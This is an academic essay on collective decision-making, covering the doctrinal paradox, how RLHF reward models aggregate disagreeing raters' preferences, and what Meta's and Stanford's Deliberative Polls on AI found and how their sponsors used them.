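Sunstein gives a reason for groups to leave some questions undecided. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that, in well-functioning legal systems, people who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. Sunstein (2007) adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that the reverse also happens. People can agree to write "freedom of speech" into a constitution while disagreeing about what it requires.

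List extends the idea from courts to collective decisions in general. Suppose all the members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, but a third of them value it for science, a third for religion and a third for tourism. Each reason would lose a vote, so voting on reasons would leave the habitat unprotected. Even if the religious reason won, officially declaring the habitat God's creation could alienate atheists who had been happy to protect it. The Colorado group agreed on AIDS policy in much this way.

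This is a strong case for silence about ultimate principles, but it doesn't remove the doctrinal paradox. Sunstein expects judges to agree on narrow questions such as whether there was a contract, yet the three judges disagree about it. Silence can also postpone a dispute. If someone later proposes a hotel inside the protected habitat, the legislators who wanted tourism may welcome it and those who wanted to preserve the site for science may not. Pettit's point about past decisions then applies, because the legislature never decided what the protection was for.

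### Who decides what counts as a premise?

Both methods assume that everyone knows which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this, since "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". Whoever settles the matter may be able to settle the outcome. An example in List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, has a cabinet deciding whether to invade a country that may have weapons of mass destruction:

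| | Does it have the weapons? | Should we invade if, and only if, it has them? | Should we invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | yes | yes | yes |
| One third | no | yes | no |
| One third | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The last third wants to invade for some other reason, such as economic gain. Suppose the chair picks two questions for a vote and deduces the answer to the third. If the cabinet votes on the first two, it decides not to invade. If it votes on the first and third, it invades and gives up the principle that only the weapons would justify doing so. If it votes on the last two, it invades and concludes that the country has the weapons, although two thirds of the cabinet think it doesn't. The chair has much the same power as the council member who decided the order of votes on coal, gas and wind.

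A chair can also influence the result by dividing or combining questions. In the retrial case, a majority answers no to both "Was the evidence inadmissible?" and "Did the police force a confession?", but yes to "Did at least one of these happen?"

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that a court facing the paradox should discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. The judges would consider factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. This takes the choice away from the chair and makes it public. But by then the judges know which method favours which side, so in the contract case, judges 1 and 2 could vote for the method that clears the defendant. Choosing the method for each type of case in advance would be safer.

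### List's three-way conflict

List's 2011 paper organises these choices around three requirements. A democratic procedure should be open to pluralism, working whatever rational opinions people hold. It should be responsive to majorities, in the limited sense that the group accepts a proposition only if a majority does. It should also be collectively consistent, which for List includes taking a position on every question.

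The cabinet can't meet all three. Responsiveness allows it to accept only these judgments: there are no weapons, it should invade if and only if there are weapons, and it should invade. Those judgments are inconsistent. The same conflict arises whenever a group has to consider three or more propositions that can't all be true, but that would be consistent if the group dropped any one. In Condorcet's cycle, these propositions are "coal is better than gas", "gas is better than wind" and "wind is better than coal".

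Any two of the requirements are compatible, so a group has to decide which to relax:

| Requirement relaxed | What the group can do | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to pluralism | Rely on a shared outlook, or on discussion, to bring opinions into a suitable pattern | The pattern may not appear. |
| Responsiveness to majorities | Vote on premises, or let a court overrule the majority | The group may adopt a judgment that most members reject. |
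| Collective consistency | Vote only on the conclusion, or accept only what a large majority accepts | The group may have no agreed reasons, or no decision. |

The large majority in the last row must exceed two thirds when three propositions conflict, as they do in the cabinet. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since a rational person's judgments don't contradict one another, the accepted propositions don't either. However, any third of the members can block a decision.

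### Can discussion make judgments fit together?

Deliberative democrats would like to take the option in the first row and rely on discussion to produce the required pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a sufficient pattern, called unidimensional alignment. It requires that people can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Single-peakedness instead requires an ordering of the options.

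Suppose three judges differ only in how strict they are. The strictest finds both a contract and a breach, the middle judge finds a contract but no breach, and the most lenient finds neither. When an odd number of people can be lined up this way, the median person is on the winning side of every vote, so the group's judgments match that person's and are consistent. The original three judges can't be lined up this way. Judge 3 would have to be at one end, as the only one to find liability, but also next to both judge 1, who agrees on the contract, and judge 2, who agrees on the breach. Someone at the end of a line has only one neighbor.

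List thinks alignment is plausible in some political disputes, since people on the left and right often take opposite sides on many issues at once. But the evidence he cites that deliberation creates structure comes from people's preferences, not their judgments, so the increases in S in Deliberative Polls don't show that discussion aligns people in this way.

Discussion could also help by producing agreement on facts. If more than three quarters of a group accept each of two premises, more than half must accept both, and the conflict disappears. But more modest persuasion can create a conflict. Suppose a group starts out rejecting two unrelated premises and the conclusion, which is a consistent position. If discussion raises support for each premise from 45% to 60%, the group now accepts both premises but still rejects the conclusion.

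Good discussion may break up an existing alignment. People who answer every question as their party does will be aligned, but deliberation encourages them to judge each premise on its merits. The more they do so, the less their view of one premise will predict their view of the next. If these views are independent, 60% support for each of two premises leaves only 36% support for a conclusion that requires both. Alignment therefore seems a less plausible result of discussion than single-peaked preferences, which only require people to compare a few options along one line. For alignment, people's positions on a single line must predict their answers to every question on the agenda.

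Discussion can still help after a group finds that its majority judgments conflict. The group can treat the votes as provisional and reconsider the linked judgments together. List's theorem on changing opinions suggests that this is better than discussing each proposition in isolation. In the contract case, the conflict would be resolved if judge 2 became convinced that the contract was valid, which would make the defendant liable. It would also be resolved if judge 3 became convinced that the contract was invalid, in which case the defendant would not be liable. If neither judge is persuaded, the court still has to choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion.

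## Why does choosing norms for AI raise the same problem?

A company that trains an AI model faces a similar choice between conclusions and reasons. It can ask people which of the model's answers are better or what principles the model should follow. People will disagree either way, and the model still has to behave somehow, so the company needs an aggregation rule, whether or not it uses that term.

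### Training on human feedback

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used at all the leading labs. Raters see a question with two answers from a language model and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores each answer, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

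The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the chance that a rater prefers x to y is e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)). That chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if x leads by one point, and 95% if x leads by three.

This makes sense if each answer has one true quality and raters disagree only because they make mistakes. If they disagree because they want different things, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and so turns many people's comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which aggregation rule this is. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", and the rater's identity is the obvious case. They proved that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks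 answers by their Borda counts. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.)

Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Here are the raters' choices beside the predictions of the best-fitting scores:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
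|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best-fitting scores instead match the total number of comparisons each answer wins. B wins seven (two against A and five against C), A wins six (three against each rival) and C wins two. The fitted scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C, so a language model trained hard enough on them would nearly always give answer B.

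This is the same profile as in the earlier vote on a library, a park and a swimming pool, with C as the pool. Without C, answer A would have the higher score. C could even be a slightly clumsier wording of B, which would produce the same rankings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models generate such near-copies all the time. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

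A company might reasonably choose B if it wants answers that few people dislike, since nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last. But making that choice by accident is hard to defend. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule and makes A win, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

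Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, proved that feedback training does follow majority preferences under assumptions they consider mild. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the result assumes that only one rater judges each pair of responses. Every comparison is then decided 1–0, so margins of victory no longer matter. But that rater's choice may not be what most people would have chosen.

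The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the three raters who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first, winning six comparisons to C's five and B's four.

Hidden context can also do harm when raters are honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, while one trained on both kinds did so 25% of the time. They then had a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. In the better of two versions, the failure rate fell to 13%, with little loss in recognising helpful answers. These figures are for reward models, not finished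 chatbots, but they suggest that averaging over raters' disagreements can hide information a developer would want.

### The case for choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should treat combining this feedback as a social choice problem and pick a rule deliberately, since different rules can choose different winners. Developers have mostly recruited raters through online labour markets. Conitzer and colleagues would instead start from everyone the system will affect and then find a manageable group to represent them, perhaps by using the methods that select citizens' assemblies, or by letting people elect or appoint representatives.

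The input should also take a form that is natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Comments in a text box meet the first two requirements but are hard to train on. Asking people to put answers in alphabetical order would be easy and usable in training, but it would reveal nothing about their values.

Their simplest proposal for combining the input is to have a jury, instead of one rater, rank each set of answers, and to merge the rankings by a rule the developer has chosen openly. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulates a vote among a representative population. This would let a developer correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but only to the extent that the model accurately predicts the ratings of people who never took part.

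Voters in an ordinary election all choose among the same options, as the town did when it ranked three power sources. Raters, however, see only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the finished system will answer questions that no rater considered. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate, which creates a problem that voting theorists never had to deal with.

### Unanimity, cycles and lost benefit

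The Borda count always respects a unanimous preference, but a reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the answers instead of setting each score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can give a higher score to an answer that every rater considers worse.

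Suppose raters care a lot about accuracy and a little about warmth, but most of the pairs they compare differ greatly in warmth and hardly at all in accuracy. If the reward model can give only limited weight to its features, the best fit puts nearly all of that weight on warmth. When one answer is slightly more accurate and slightly colder than another, the reward model then gives the lower score to the answer raters prefer.

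Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that this failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks. In an idealised setting, they could prevent it by changing the data so that the compared answers differed equally in every direction. The proofs establish that the failure is possible but not that it is common, and real reward models are far larger than the ones studied.

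Condorcet cycles are a further difficulty. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, and that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Mackie would object that the proof uses randomly generated rankings. Its assumptions are looser than those of an impartial culture, but the simulated raters still don't share reasons the way real people do. But the evidence that cycles are rare comes from elections with a handful of candidates, and a chatbot can answer a question in millions of ways.

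Some researchers would use chance instead of forcing a cycle into a ranking. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other mixture of answers would, on average, beat this one in a majority vote. With the five raters above, the rule always gives A. With the town's original three blocs, it would choose coal, gas and wind a third of the time each. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, approximates this rule by having models compete to produce the answer people prefer. Varying the answer seems fair when someone asks for an opinion on a contested subject, but chance would be a poor way to decide whether to explain how to make a nerve agent.

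None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. If mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by ten, then mentioning them is better on average, but the comparisons still go four to one against it.

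Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit people actually get, whereas the metric distortion discussed earlier compares distances. It depends on β, a measure of how reliably raters choose the answer they like better. When β is high, people with mild and strong preferences make the same choices, so the data contain less information about how strong those preferences are. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At a β of 10, this means no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average benefit. Nash learning achieves this limit when β is large. Standard feedback training has at least twice the distortion, which can grow exponentially with β when training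 includes the penalty for straying from the original model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model tends to give. Without this mismatch, a version of standard training that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as refining the first than as refuting it. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers their own model would give.

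### Preferences or justified norms?

All of this work looks for better ways to combine preferences, but a rival view is that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, despite their different moral beliefs. Such principles might come from an overlap between moral traditions, or from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

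In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that raters seldom report their own preferences anyway. A developer who asks raters which answer is less harmful is asking them to judge by a standard. Majorities can be bad at this. If most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, training on their choices will teach a model to treat it as harmless. In another example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. They may be right about that, but it hardly settles whether the chatbot should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that people most exposed to a harm might count for more in judging it. More generally, they want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on standards for AI systems that suit the systems' roles, such as that of a good assistant.

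This is Elster's complaint about treating citizens as shoppers, and it seems right about the copyright case. But aggregation is still needed, because authors, readers and software companies will propose different standards, and someone has to decide which objections are reasonable enough to justify a veto.

Agreed principles also leave a lot undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that in a substantial share of rated comparisons, the written principles conflict or favour neither answer. The doctrinal paradox can also return. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request if, and only if, the user probably means harm and the answer would help them do it. If three raters split as the judges did in the contract case, majority votes on the two conditions imply refusal, but two of the three raters would have the chatbot answer.

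Conitzer and colleagues sketch a compromise in which raters must justify their rankings with principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately and then to combine the scores. This would at least show whether people disagree about the principles or about how to apply them.

### What discussion could add

If preferences are the right input, discussion could improve them. Well-off users of the admissions chatbot might change their minds after hearing from a student who couldn't have afforded college without a grant. Discussion might also reveal strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly and evenly split. (A cheaper remedy is to ask each person for two comparisons, which under some conditions is enough to tell them apart.)

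Meta-agreement would be of limited help. The five raters' rankings are already single-peaked along the line A, B, C, but the Borda count still does not choose the Condorcet winner. A company could therefore organise an excellent discussion and then lose the benefit by training its model in the standard way. People also could not discuss every comparison, but they could more realistically discuss a few contested kinds of request, such as medical advice or political satire, and write guidance for the raters.

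Discussion matters more if norms have to be justified to the people they affect. A philosopher or a company can guess what others would find unacceptable, but the people affected may have objections that nobody else thought of. They may also accept a rule without sharing one another's reasons, as the activists and fundamentalists did in Colorado. But discussion still ends in a vote when time runs out, and Lafont can still ask why people who weren't in the room should accept the result.

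### Which public?

Every method so far assumes a group whose judgements count. Political theorists call the problem of deciding who belongs to that group the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

Existing boundaries mostly settle who votes in a national election, but they don't settle who should choose the norms for a chatbot available worldwide. Its raters are a poor substitute for the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooling the choices of unrepresentative contractors doesn't yield society's preferences. Its users are a better candidate, but they leave out non-users it affects, such as a novelist whose book it copies or a person whose face appears in a fake photograph. Conitzer and colleagues' answer is to include everyone affected, but that includes small children and animals, who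 would need others to speak for them. With one vote per person, people in India and China would also have about a third of the votes on what a chatbot may say in Peru.

One way to avoid the problem is to make fewer decisions collectively. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to choosing a restaurant as a group, where people can split up if their tastes differ too much. Each country could have its own system, or developers could collect feedback and then group people who gave similar answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise prefer many systems with different norms to one that serves humanity's combined preferences. In the extreme case, each user would have personal settings.

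Personal settings work well for things like tone or length, where the user bears nearly all the consequences, but not when the harm falls on someone else, since a person who wants help with a nerve agent would switch the safeguard off. A shared rule is also hard to avoid when a single institution serves everybody, as a national government does, or when separate systems have to interact and might conflict.

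Some settings fall between these cases because they mainly affect the user but other people care about them. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies to AI Sen's theorem that no rule can accept all preferences, respect unanimity and give even two people the final say over a private matter of their own. Suppose Ann and Bob share a chatbot subscription that lets only one of them turn on explicit fiction. Ann would most like nobody to have it, but would rather have it herself than let Bob enjoy it. Bob thinks it would do Ann good, so he would most like her to have it, then himself, then nobody. Ann's right to decide for herself rules out her having it, and Bob's rules out nobody having it. Bob therefore gets it, even though both of them would rather Ann had it.

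When private choices add up, it is harder to defend the natural response of ignoring what people want for other users. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that personalised systems will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, which affects everyone who shares a democracy with them. People also disagree about which matters are private. Some see whether a chatbot may mock a religion as a personal setting, while others see it as a concern of the whole community, so leaving it to each user gives the first group what it wants.

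## What have Deliberative Polls on AI found, and what did sponsors do with them?

In October 2023, Meta asked people in four countries whether chatbots should be able to say things that some people find offensive. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a weekend of discussion, 42% to 51% of participants, depending on the country, would allow this if users knew about it. At least 69% in each country wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is.

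Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has helped run several Deliberative Polls on AI, including this one. Meta calls its polls Community Forums.

| Poll | Date | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta Community Forum | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users |
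| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Proposals in Colorado's AI law |
| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | not stated | AI agents |
| Meta Community Forum | November 2025 | about 550 in India and the US | size not stated | AI glasses and other wearable devices |

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information.

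### Chatbots in four countries

For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited about 4,000 of these and used the rest as a control group, which makes the groups more alike because everyone in both had expressed interest. But only 39% of those invited took part, and in Germany participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the deliberation.

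These are the shares of participants who supported six of the proposals before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
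| Chatbots use the user's online activity to personalise their answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
| Chatbots are as humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Chatbots offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |
| Users interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law | 65% → 64% | 50% → 47% | 50% → 48% | 46% → 42% |

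Percentages like these can exaggerate how far people changed their minds, because some participants began with no opinion. Chang and colleagues also compared the change in participants' average rating of each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the change among controls. Of the 144 comparisons, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but it had no detectable effect in most comparisons.

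The largest change was in Brazil, where the average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points relative to the controls. The same proposal changed most in the United States, where its rating fell by 0.6. In Spain, the largest change was a rise of 1.0 for using past conversations if users know and can delete them. In Germany, it was a rise of 1.0 for having chatbots get their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country, but about half of that rise relative to the controls came from a fall in the controls' own rating.

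Participants' opinions on using people's online activity and on making chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default did not change significantly in any country, relative to that country's controls. Chang and colleagues regard such stable opinions as results too, since participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

The countries differed most on personalisation. Twice as many Brazilians as Germans were willing to let chatbots use people's online activity. On a general question about whether chatbots should be humanlike, support rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany.

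### Agents and glasses

In the 2024 forum, participants considered nineteen proposals about AI agents. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, published by Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab, reports that they wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembered their preferences, rather than have memory on by default or be asked about it only once. They also wanted agents to be open about the tasks they completed. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they preferred agents that suited their culture or region to standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues.

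A year later, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the Industry-Wide Forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in India and the United States were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Like the participants in 2024, they wanted agents to adapt to different cultures. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from location or language. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a larger forum for 2026, but its results do not seem to have appeared by early December.

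Meta, which sells AI glasses, also organised the forum on wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that are always processing their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. The average rating for glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first was 5.6 both before and after deliberation.

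The forum also asked who should decide how people use the glasses. These are the shares of Americans who supported each answer after deliberating:

| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, guided by social norms | 68% | 49% | 84% |
| The workplace or school | not asked | 80% | not asked |
| Governments | 39% | 36% | 15% |
| Companies | 24% | 34% | 15% |
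| The AI assistant | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 24% | 17% | 45% |

Support for letting workplaces and schools decide rose by 18 points, the largest increase in the table. Support for government rules in public places also appears to have grown, from 32% to 39%. However, the average rating hardly moved, and the share of participants without an opinion fell from 11% to 3%.

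### What the publics had in common

Participants in every country wanted to know what an AI system was doing and to have some control over it, though they didn't always want more information. In 2023, the share of American participants who thought a chatbot should remind users in every response that it is a bot fell from 34% to 19%, and in Spain it fell from 22% to 6%. Participants seem to have decided that constant reminders would be a nuisance.

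Deliberation also tended to make people more positive about AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures, by between 1 percentage point (South Africa) and 12 (Turkey). These figures are not adjusted for changes in the control groups, and one might suspect that events sponsored by a technology company would produce this result.

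However, a Deliberative Poll on the use of AI in government had a similar result. An abstract in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes this experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin and Siu. Participants discussed using AI to help decide where refugees should live, how to help people on welfare find work, and whether to release prisoners on parole. After learning more about these uses, they were more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions. The experiment had a control group, so news about AI is unlikely to explain the change.

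What happens between polls may affect opinion more than a weekend of discussion does. Before the 2023 forum, 50% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before the wearables forum two years later, 38% of a new sample did. That fall of about 12 points was larger than the increase during either event.

### Ratings without rankings

These polls reveal little about whether majority preferences on AI form cycles, because participants rated nearly all the proposals one at a time. Suppose two groups of three people rate different ways of setting rules for AI glasses from 0 to 10:

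| | Users decide | Companies decide | Governments decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | | | |
| Ann | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Cleo | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| **Second group** | | | |
| Dan | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Eve | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Femi | 2 | 9 | 10 |

A table of results would look the same for both groups. Two out of three people support each option, and the average ratings are 5.7 for users, 5.7 for companies and 6.7 for governments. But in the first group, majorities prefer users to companies, companies to governments, and governments to users, which is a cycle. In the second group, majorities prefer users to both alternatives, so users are the Condorcet winner even though governments have the highest average.

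Researchers could tell the two groups apart if they had each participant's ratings, but the published tables contain only averages and totals.

When far more people support one option than another, the support figures can show which would win a head-to-head vote, even without rankings. For glasses in private settings, 84% supported letting users decide and 15% supported letting companies decide. At least 68% must therefore have supported the first but not the second, so letting users decide would win a vote between the two. But the figures can't show whether it would also beat having no rules, which 45% supported.

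Ratings also let people support conflicting proposals. In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to avoid romance, and 64% wanted users to be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way. At least 42% must have supported both. Only 38% supported a similar proposal about users' freedom that explicitly mentioned romantic relationships. A company could cite the 64% or the 38%, depending on which policy it preferred.

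The 2023 forum did ask participants to choose among rival options on one issue, which was how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. The American answers after deliberation were as follows:

| Every response | Periodically | Only when the user registers | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 37% | 39% | 3% |

Chang and colleagues report that telling users when they register was the most popular option, though it did not have a majority. The options can be ordered from the most reminders to the fewest. If Americans' preferences were single-peaked along that order, everyone who wanted a reminder with every response would prefer periodic reminders to a single notice at registration. Periodic reminders would then beat the single notice by 56% to 42%, and would be the Condorcet winner.

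On the same assumption, a single notice would win in Germany, while Brazil and Spain would be almost evenly divided. A developer who adopted the most popular first choice might give Americans a rule that most of them liked less than another option on the list. The organisers would have had to ask for second choices to find out.

### What the sponsors did

In South Korea, President Moon promised in advance to accept the result of the poll on nuclear reactors. No sponsor of a poll on AI seems to have made a similar promise. Before a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds, Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) described the participants' recommendations as "non-binding". Meta has since promised to publish updates on how each forum affects its decisions, but this does not commit it to following the recommendations.

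Meta says the 2022 forum played a direct role in "mute assist", a speech-detection tool it made available to people who build public virtual worlds. Outsiders can confirm that the tool exists, but not whether Meta would have built it without the forum.

The claims about AI are harder to check. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the 2023 results informed the company's approach to chatbot memory and helped a team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style. For the second claim, Meta names no product whose behaviour outsiders could compare before and after the change.

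Meta lets people delete details that its assistant remembers about them, which fits what participants wanted. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) shows that the company already had a command for deleting information from AI chats in September 2023, a month before the forum. The forum therefore can't have given Meta the idea of letting users delete information, though it may have encouraged the company to extend this kind of control to memory.

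In its account of the 2023 results, Meta also mentions an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. Depending on the country, 74% to 84% of participants supported this. But support was higher in every country, at 78% to 88%, when users could also see and delete their chat history.

TipRanks, an investment website, quotes Meta's announcement that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Meta said it would notify users beforehand and pointed to its existing controls over advertisements. At the 2023 forum, participants had supported using past conversations to improve the chatbot if users knew about it. They had also been much more willing to let a chatbot use someone's online activity if that person gave permission. None of the 36 proposals in the main comparison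 mentioned advertising, so it is unknown whether participants would have accepted the new policy or considered notification enough.

*Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta's account of its forum on agents, concludes that the public in the five countries supports a vision of personalised AI. It links this to Meta's own plans for "personal superintelligence" but announces no product changes. Meta's summary of the Industry-Wide Forum doesn't announce any either. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, said that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere took the results as support for what it was already doing.

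The poll on Colorado's law concerned decisions that belong to a legislature. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says that participants discussed the use of predictive algorithms in employment, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use these systems. The Colorado sample was small, and even a perfectly random sample of 52 people could easily be off by 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Legislators would therefore have had good reason to be cautious about following the poll on a closely divided issue.

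GovTech, a news site about technology in government, reports that Colorado postponed enforcement of the law from February to June 2026, and that a working group approved a framework for protecting consumers while changing the disputed rules. It isn't clear that the poll influenced either step.

### Who controls the agenda?

A critic could object that company-run forums make a company look accountable while leaving it in control, because the company chooses the questions and decides what to do about the answers. Fishkin said of the Industry-Wide Forum that "we're building trust". If such events increase public trust in AI companies without giving the public any power over them, the companies benefit whether or not they follow the results.

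Meta's forums give this objection some support. In 2023, Meta chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. The proposals were mostly about how chatbots should behave, not about whether Meta should build them or how it should make money from them. Some proposals also mentioned a benefit but no drawback. Under one, for example, chatbots would use past conversations "to offer the best user experience". The briefing gave arguments on both sides, but the proposal participants rated included only an argument in favour.

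Under Meta's criteria, a topic should be important, involve hard trade-offs, and have several possible solutions that affect a whole area of policy instead of a single product. These criteria are sensible for a discussion of principles, but they tend to exclude the specific product decisions on which it would be easiest to see whether a forum had made any difference.

The organisers reply that outsiders protect the process from the sponsor's influence. In 2023, an advisory committee checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts, and YouGov recruited the participants. For the Industry-Wide Forum, reviewers of the briefing included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and academics from two Indian institutions. Involving several companies also makes it harder for any one of them to shape the agenda around its own products. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for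 Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

After criticism of the earlier forums, the Stanford lab and Meta announced further changes in 2025. Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. The lab would hold calls to tell past participants what Meta had done. Meta explains the slow pace of change by saying that many forums address long-term questions, so their results may influence multiple decisions over several years.

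These safeguards make a sponsor less likely to get whatever answers it wants. The published results include some inconvenient for Meta, such as strong opposition to glasses that record without being prompted. A forum designed purely for publicity would probably have left out that topic or kept the answers private.

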